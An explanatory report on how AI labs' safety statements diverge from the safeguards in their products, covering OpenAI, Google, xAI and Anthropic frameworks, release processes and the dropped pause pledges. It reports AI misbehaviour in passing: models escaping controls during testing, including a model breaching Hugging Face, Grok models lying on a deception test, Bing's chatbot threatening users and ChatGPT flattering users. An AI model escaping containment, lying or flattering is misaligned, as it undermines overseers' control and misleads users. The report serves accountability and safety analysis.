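# Why AI Labs' Stated Safety Priorities Diverge from the Safeguards in Their Products

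## What labs promise and what protects users of their products

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that build large language models. These models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write and hold conversations. The public mostly uses them through products, especially chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People use these chatbots for homework and coding, and also for life advice and support in a crisis.

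The labs say publicly that safety is their first priority, or close to it. Yet several have released products with weaker protections than a reader of those statements would expect, and the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades the labs, found that they do less on safety than they say. Judging any one case requires knowing what kind of statement the lab made and what safeguards the product actually had.

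### Six kinds of statement

Labs make safety statements in at least six forms, some of which bind the company much more than others. OpenAI uses all six, so its documents are a convenient example.

A lab's broadest promise is its mission statement. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". Nobody can test a chatbot against that, though it can carry some legal weight. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions when they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. One condition requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, but it doesn't require any particular filter or test in ChatGPT.

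A usage policy consists mostly of rules for customers, though it can look like a safety promise. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbids people to use the company's services for threats, fraud, weapons development, the promotion of self-harm and much else, and anyone who breaks the rules may lose access. In a few sentences, OpenAI also commits to monitor and enforce the policy and to build age-appropriate safeguards for teenagers. The wording is soft ("designed to reduce exposure") and sets no level of protection that an outsider could measure. OpenAI also changes the policy often, with 14 changelog entries since February 2021. In November 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest changes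 on children and teens as clarifications, so a parent who wants to know whether the protection became stricter has to compare the old and new texts.

The closest labs come to a conditional promise is a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and what the lab will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that this committee can delay a release until the company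 resolves a safety concern.

For most users, the framework's scope matters more than its procedures. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" in the framework only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that deepens one teenager's despair falls far below that threshold, so OpenAI could comply fully with the framework while it happened. OpenAI says its wider set of safeguards also addresses lesser harms, but the framework's thresholds do not cover those harms.

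Frameworks also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting this framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI had published a second framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit new California and European Union law. Its risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three areas in the older framework.

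A behaviour specification describes how a model ought to act. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the text is partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what current models do, and that it covers "the model, not the entire product". Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use.

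*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations, each built around one clause of the Spec, and used another model to grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures are a poor measure of danger, since the prompts are simple and everyday, and failing to write a haiku counts as much as mishandling a crisis. But they make it hard to treat the Spec as a description of what users get. Some passages are still promises in the ordinary sense, such as the commitment not to optimise replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

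When a lab releases a big new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A card is a record of past work and commits the lab to little beyond the card's accuracy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a more demanding requirement, that labs produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

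Finally, marketing claims reach the most people and carry the fewest caveats. They appear in advertisements, launch posts and executives' testimony. They may also bind a company more tightly than its framework does, because a lab can amend its framework but cannot exempt itself from the consumer-protection laws that forbid deceptive advertising in many countries.

### One message and the layers around it

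OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described a "stack of layered safeguards" in ChatGPT. Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that they want to hurt themselves.

Before the model receives the message, the company's software puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the company above outside developers and developers above users, so a user should not be able to cancel a safety rule by asking. The system prompt is also the quickest layer to change, because the company does not have to retrain the model. When a model update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night. On Monday it began a full return to the older model, which took about 24 hours. If the teenager has switched on memory, the software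 also adds details from earlier chats to the message.

Classifiers are separate programs that work alongside the model and label content as allowed or harmful. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks the reply before or while the user sees it. In a later overview of how it protects users, OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and a router that redirects sensitive conversations.

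When the model writes its answer, the user's protection comes from the model's training. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and point people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The company reported that GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o did. It did not say how often GPT-4o gave such responses, so the remaining risk is unknown.

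If the reply breaks the rules anyway, the output classifier should block it. OpenAI sets stricter blocking for minors and for people who have not logged in. Every classifier needs a threshold, and setting it low enough to catch more harmful replies also blocks more harmless conversations. OpenAI conceded that some content got through because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

Product features also protect users. ChatGPT shows a reminder to take a break during very long sessions, and in August 2025 OpenAI was planning parental controls. The extra protections for under-18s applied "when we know the user is under the age of 18", so a sixteen-year-old whom the system took for an adult would have had an adult's safeguards. OpenAI has continued to add age rules since then. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT will cut practical weapons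 information for under-18s.

The last layer is account review, and the teenager's message would probably not have reached it. OpenAI said that when users plan to harm others, its systems send the conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It said that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy. It has referred threats to others, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for that number, so a reader cannot tell whether 200 is most of the serious threats or a small part of them. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027.

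Of these layers, only the trained behaviour is a model-level safeguard, which stays with the model wherever a company uses it. The others are product-level safeguards, which exist only where somebody has built them and switched them on. Outside the labs, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* draws a similar distinction for extreme misuse such as weapons and cyberattacks. It separates model-level measures (filtering the training data, and later training) from deployment-level ones (monitoring and access control), and adds a governance level for the tests that inform a release decision.

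Engineers call layering safeguards in this way defence in depth, so that if one layer misses something, another should catch it. This helps more when the layers fail for different reasons. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that trained behaviour can weaken in long conversations. A classifier that checks each reply separately might miss a slow drift for much the same reason the model does.

### The path to release

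Safeguards get into a product, or fail to, along a fairly regular path. The company first has to write down what it will protect against and give somebody the job. What follows is the sequence for a ChatGPT model update, as laid out in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

1. Training. Engineers take a base model, show it good answers, and then use reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.
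2. Offline evaluations. Staff run the candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
3. Expert spot checks. Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
4. Safety evaluations. Some of these can block a launch. For models that might be at the frontier, staff also test for dangerous capabilities. Those models, and risky new product features, go through red-teaming as well, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the system misbehave.
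5. A/B test. A small number of real users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.
6. Launch decision and rollout. Somebody weighs the results and says yes or no. For big launches the company publishes a system card.
7. Monitoring. Staff watch early use and feedback and, if things go badly, return users to the older model.

Members of the public are already using the model by the fifth step of this path, so part of the testing consists of exposing them to it. Only some of the tests could block a launch in May 2025, and those dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception mainly to track progress, but it promised then to treat such behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

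The path has since been extended to start earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) starts with containing models in isolated computing environments during research, followed by testing and monitoring while its own staff use them, and then public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had tightened these stages after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

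### What counts as a divergence

A divergence is a difference between a lab's stated priority and the deployed safeguard, the protection actually working in the product, that a reasonable reader of the statement would not expect. It takes four forms, which some invented examples can illustrate:

- A promise broken: a lab pledges two weeks of outside testing for every new model and releases one after three days.
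- A promise read narrowly: a lab promises to test every "major" model, then labels a sweeping update minor and skips the tests.
- A promise rewritten: a lab's framework requires a certain safeguard at a certain capability level, and the lab deletes the requirement a month before its next model gets there.
- A risk that no promise or test covered: a lab checks a companion chatbot for weapons advice and hate speech, and nobody checks whether it urges lonely users to drop their friends.

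The last form is the most open to dispute, since the company has not broken a specific promise. Whether it counts depends on who the reasonable reader is. A specialist knows that a safety framework may cover only mass casualties, but a parent who has read that safety is the company's top priority does not. If the company addressed its statement to parents, their reading seems the fairer one to use.

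A safeguard can fail even when a lab keeps its promise. A lab might announce a filter for weapons questions, say that it misses a few in every thousand, and run it as announced. If one dangerous answer gets out, the harm may be as bad as if the lab had broken its promise, but the lab did what it said and misled nobody.

Real cases are seldom clear-cut, and judging them often depends on when the company learned of a weakness and when it disclosed it. Once a company has warned the public about a weakness, readers can expect some failures of that kind. If its staff knew of the weakness for months while its public statements left it out, the same failure starts to look like a divergence.

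Three things could plausibly cause such gaps. Launch pressure means that a release date, a rival or a growth target influences how much testing a company does and how it uses the results. Siloing means that work is divided so that the people who know of a risk have no set way to change the product. Model-level framing means treating a product as safe because the model inside it passed its safety tests. More than one of these causes can affect a single release, and sometimes none does, because nobody at the company foresaw the risk.

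## Writing a safety promise that can be checked

Nobody outside a company can show that it has broken a promise to "put safety first". Outsiders can check a promise only if its wording is more specific, and five questions help to tell whether it is:

1. Which products does it cover? A promise about "frontier models" may leave out an update, a faster version of an old model, or a tool that only the company's staff use.
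2. What triggers it? The trigger might be a test score, a date, or somebody's judgement that a model has become dangerous.
3. What must the company then do? "Strengthen safeguards" leaves much more room than "do not release".
4. Who decides whether the model has reached the trigger, and whether the response is good enough?
5. Can the company change the promise before it has to keep it?

The terms of a safety promise are often in the small print. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address, including small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In doubtful cases, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it would have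 to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Someone who knew only the main commitment, to hold a dangerous model back until its safeguards are ready, would probably not expect that exception.

*The current state of RSPs*, a forum post about responsible scaling policies (Anthropic's name for its safety framework), proposes a blunter check called the LeCun test. A policy passes if it would still work when another company adopted it and put it in the hands of someone who thinks the safety worries are mostly nonsense. The post concedes that nobody knows how to write a policy that passes without being extremely conservative, because it is hard to design good tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Some vagueness in these policies is therefore unavoidable, and it can be hard to tell from vagueness that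 suits the company.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House got 15 AI companies to agree to eight voluntary commitments, including ones to test models for dangerous abilities and mark AI-made images. Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described.

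The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

Some of the best results are less impressive than they look. Every company reported what its models can do, but those reports also serve as advertising. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-made content, but those that make no audio or image models got most of those points automatically. The eight that make such models averaged 84%. Among the lowest results, no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection earned the one for empowering trust and safety teams.

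Companies scored lowest of all eight commitments on the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and either figure puts the commitment last. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the companies with no points but gives it full marks in the score tables.

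The scores are probably a better measure of disclosure than of safety. The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may still have acted, and a lab may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A point is also weak evidence of safety. On "protecting children", the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

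The scores show how hard it is to judge vague promises. The two scorers used the same documents but disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. The commitments' coverage also changed between signings, from models more powerful than any in the industry in July 2023 to models more powerful than the company's own best in September. Under the July wording, a company could have released its most powerful model yet without the commitments applying to it, as long as a rival already had a more powerful one.

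Safety frameworks should be easier to check, because they name thresholds and responses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to and violations of these frameworks, says companies tend not to keep to them when they conflict with releasing a model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against four labs. The group's claims should be read alongside the labs' own documents and replies.

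### The safeguards OpenAI said it did not owe

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, describes a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

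Under its framework, OpenAI must secure a model at that level against theft, guard against misuse by customers, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means the model acting against its instructions, for example by sabotaging research while OpenAI's staff are using it. OpenAI described extensive protections against misuse in the system card, but it did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement and argued instead that it didn't apply.

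The argument rests on a phrase in the neighbouring column of the same table, where OpenAI warns that a model skilled at hacking could escape the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

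The framework gives this reading some support. In a separate table of abilities that it is still researching, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy together with High capability in any of the three tracked areas. But the Midas Project's reading fits the cybersecurity entry better, because the autonomy condition there appears in the description of the risk and not in the list of required safeguards beside it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it might make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI would need to demonstrate low autonomy in a safeguards report, and could not use it as a reason to skip the report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, also took High cyber capability to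 trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The post qualified this with "probably", so the text was not entirely clear even to a careful reader with no stake in this launch.

It is also unclear whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The system card also reports tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes the judgement look less secure, although it doesn't show that the model could plan and run an attack unaided. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks.

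Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law, which now requires large labs to follow their own frameworks. A spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing process and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that it lacked autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

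That last criticism holds even if OpenAI always intended the narrower meaning, because it published that meaning only in the launch document of the first model the rule would have affected. The disputed safeguards concern use inside OpenAI, so customers lost no protection directly, but risks inside a lab can still reach other people. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a different, unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that this was one of several recent incidents in which labs' models escaped their controls during testing.

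### Google and the question of what counts as new

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to evaluating an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Most readers would call a score that more than doubled a material increase. Puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but the wording that Gallagher quotes covers performance in general.

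The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations, and said these confirmed that the model was safe to launch. If so, Google may well have kept its promise to test, but outsiders can't tell because they haven't seen which tests it ran or what it found.

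A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, which would mean Google relied on a predecessor's safety record. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Google had earlier treated Deep Think as needing its own checks. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it said Deep Think was still in safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. That makes it harder to accept the first reply as complete.

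A lab can also change when a commitment applies by changing the test. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness, AI self-regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* says Gemini 3 Pro reportedly solved 11 of Google's 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro models. Google introduced a harder set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of its 13 challenges. Google said the old challenges would soon be inadequate to measure growing abilities, which is a sound reason to replace them. But the digital rights group points out that a model might cross a danger threshold on the old test and fall below it on the new one without becoming any safer. A lab could avoid most of the doubt by publishing results on both sets and saying beforehand which set determines whether the commitment applies.

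Google also revised the framework's triggers in version 3.1 by adding "Tracked Capability Levels", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These levels trigger an assessment before a model becomes dangerous enough to reach a critical level, which leaves more time to prepare safeguards, but they don't specify when an update counts as a new model.

### A clear limit at xAI

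Of the four labs, xAI wrote the rule that is easiest to check. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. xAI and other companies had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version, which contained the MASK rule, came out in August, six months after the company's own deadline.

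One week later, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model. That reasoning is understandable, since people mostly ask such a model for code, not facts or advice. But a coding model often acts on a user's computer and then reports what it did, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater there. If xAI meant the limit only for chat models, it should have said so when it set the limit. By Gallagher's account, it explained the exception only after a model had exceeded the limit.

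These scores are easy to misread because MASK results can be reported as a rate of either lying or honesty. The 71.9% breaches the limit only if it is a rate of lying. Gallagher also gives a 49% "honesty rate" for a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, and places it slightly under the limit, which is correct only if that figure is also a rate of dishonesty. If so, Grok 4.1 Thinking met the limit by one percentage point. A promise that is easy to check can therefore still allow a good deal of harm, since xAI could release a model that lied in almost half of the test cases.

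xAI's framework also seems to lack a rule for what happens after a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that no procedure at xAI connects a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so this finding rests on public evidence.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

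The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. The Midas Project considers it the strongest safety commitment any frontier lab had made. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet the required safety standard.

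Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low from the measures it plans to take itself. The old policy combined the two. The new one keeps the capability thresholds but has weaker requirements for what the company must do when a model reaches one.

Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The Midas Project objects that the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is now voluntary, while the legally binding framework is vague. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that the Responsible Scaling Policy can stay focused on its most central measures against catastrophic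 risk rather than address every legal obligation. This is a reasonable way to organise documents, but it also lets Anthropic weaken the more demanding one without changing what it is legally required to do.

### Karnofsky's case for revising promises

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest public case for the change on the day of the release, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views and not Anthropic's. He helped design the original policy and spent months in 2023 urging labs to adopt such policies. In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

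His main argument is that requiring a company to pause when a model reaches a certain capability discourages the candid risk assessment the policy was supposed to produce. Tests for such capabilities are rarely conclusive, so somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If they decide it has, the company may lose months of work and a great deal of money while its rivals continue. Karnofsky writes that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but it increases as models get closer to the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, gives the same incentive as one of the reasons for the update and notes that it could leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk.

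Anthropic's main justification is that the danger from advanced AI depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic stopped and the others didn't, the world might be no safer. The lead could pass to less careful companies, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

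Karnofsky also argues that the old policy was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". He now prefers ambitious goals to hard commitments. A company that doesn't have to stop work whenever it admits to a danger can perhaps describe that danger more openly.

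He anticipated several objections, including that a voluntary pause across the industry might still be possible. The post also addresses whether Anthropic was signalling that it would be the first to defect, whether regulators would take companies' promises less seriously, and why the company could not have waited until the last moment in case the more ambitious safeguards worked out.

### What the critics answer

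The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as an explicit commitment and urged outsiders to hold the company to it. The commenter exempted Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed clear and consistent. Another commenter disputed that exemption, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. These are individual recollections, but they count against the argument that the policy was always revisable, because a clause allowing revision doesn't help much if the company's own staff tell people something firmer.

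Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it benefited from people's reactions to them. If a promise to stop led employees to join or critics to hold back, the company keeps those benefits after withdrawing the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, responded that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post then asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

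Others had predicted something like this. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns, however safety-minded the company was at the start. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong.

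Karnofsky's point about pressure is convincing, since people tend to find reasons not to reach a conclusion that would cost them money. But it counts at least as much against letting a company judge its own models as it does against fixed consequences. A company could keep the duty to pause and have someone with no stake in the launch decide whether a model had reached the threshold. Without that duty, the public may get a franker account of the risk, but it loses the assurance that the company will stop. Anthropic did announce the change openly, and a senior advocate explained the reasons at length, whereas OpenAI explained its intended meaning in a note deep inside a system card.

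### Pause pledges at the other labs

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks generally, but they still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns.

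By then Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that every such call depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms they can all verify. No company has offered to go first, and the proposals do not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

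In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also pledged to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, so it had to decide what the pledge meant.

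OpenAI did slow down after the Hugging Face breach, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold on August 18, though smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, and on September 1 it rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

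These delays were costly, and OpenAI published a good deal about the new protections. It could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it restarted the large run. An outsider cannot check this against the 2025 framework, because OpenAI never set out there what a Critical standard would require. At the end of September, four weeks after judging Astra safe enough to release, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

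## Dividing safety work among teams, and what departing staff say about it

A safety promise changes a product only if someone at the company has the job of carrying it out. Large labs divide that job among several groups. Catastrophic-risk researchers test whether a model could help people build weapons or might escape the company's control. Policy staff write the rules for customers, and trust-and-safety reviewers look for people who break them. Product managers decide how the chatbot works and track how many people use it.

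Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot for five hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends. If the company's safety work is siloed, the catastrophic-risk researchers have no reason to study him, and the reviewers never open his account because he breaks no rule. He looks like a loyal customer in the product manager's figures. A researcher elsewhere in the company may suspect that this kind of use does harm, and may write a paper about it, but nobody has to act on the paper.

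Companies have good reasons to divide safety work. Checking whether a model helps with biological weapons takes different skills from reviewing abusive accounts, and testers who answered to a product manager might find it harder to fail that manager's product. Division causes problems when neither of two teams is responsible for a risk, or when the responsible team cannot delay a release. A careful company would name an owner for each harm it can foresee and give that owner a test that stops the release if the product fails.

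In the first half of 2024, OpenAI had three main safety teams, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. A long-standing division worked on concrete harms such as racial bias and misinformation. The Preparedness team tested for catastrophic risks, and the Superalignment team worked on existential risks from far more advanced AI. None of the three was clearly responsible for users becoming too attached to ChatGPT, though the first could have taken on the problem.

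### OpenAI's work on emotional reliance

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence on chatbots as early as 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

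By 2020, outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model. One such product, Replika, let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

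Staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while their opponents said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Neither change made anyone responsible for finding out whether people were becoming dependent on chatbots, and OpenAI did not study its own users' attachment to ChatGPT until 2024.

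The product team, meanwhile, was learning to measure how often people returned to ChatGPT. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial because the company's researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. But the return rate rises both when users find the product helpful and when they cannot stop using it.

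The question of manipulation came up again in 2023, after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. In long conversations, Bing's chatbot made threatening comments and told a Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff discussed this as a problem of "misaligned models". Within three years, they had treated much the same worry first as a question about what customers may build and later as a question about how models behave, but neither discussion produced a test that ChatGPT had to pass.

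### The study with MIT

OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being grew out of a voice feature it demonstrated in May 2024. The voice sighed and paused for breath, and outside testers with early access started thanking it more often. When the testing ended, some told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) specialising in how people interact with computers. That autumn they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a trial with 981 people.

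*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which each participant used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Together they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with ChatGPT and three kinds of conversation topic. They tracked four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

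Voice made no difference, which surprised the researchers. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The first result is firmer because the researchers randomly assigned who got a voice. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so the second result may mean that heavy use makes people lonelier or that lonely people use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show how they would have fared without it. Even without knowing which causes which, a company can still learn that its most frequent users include many of its most vulnerable ones.

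The paper appeared in March 2025. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the behaviour "on our radar".

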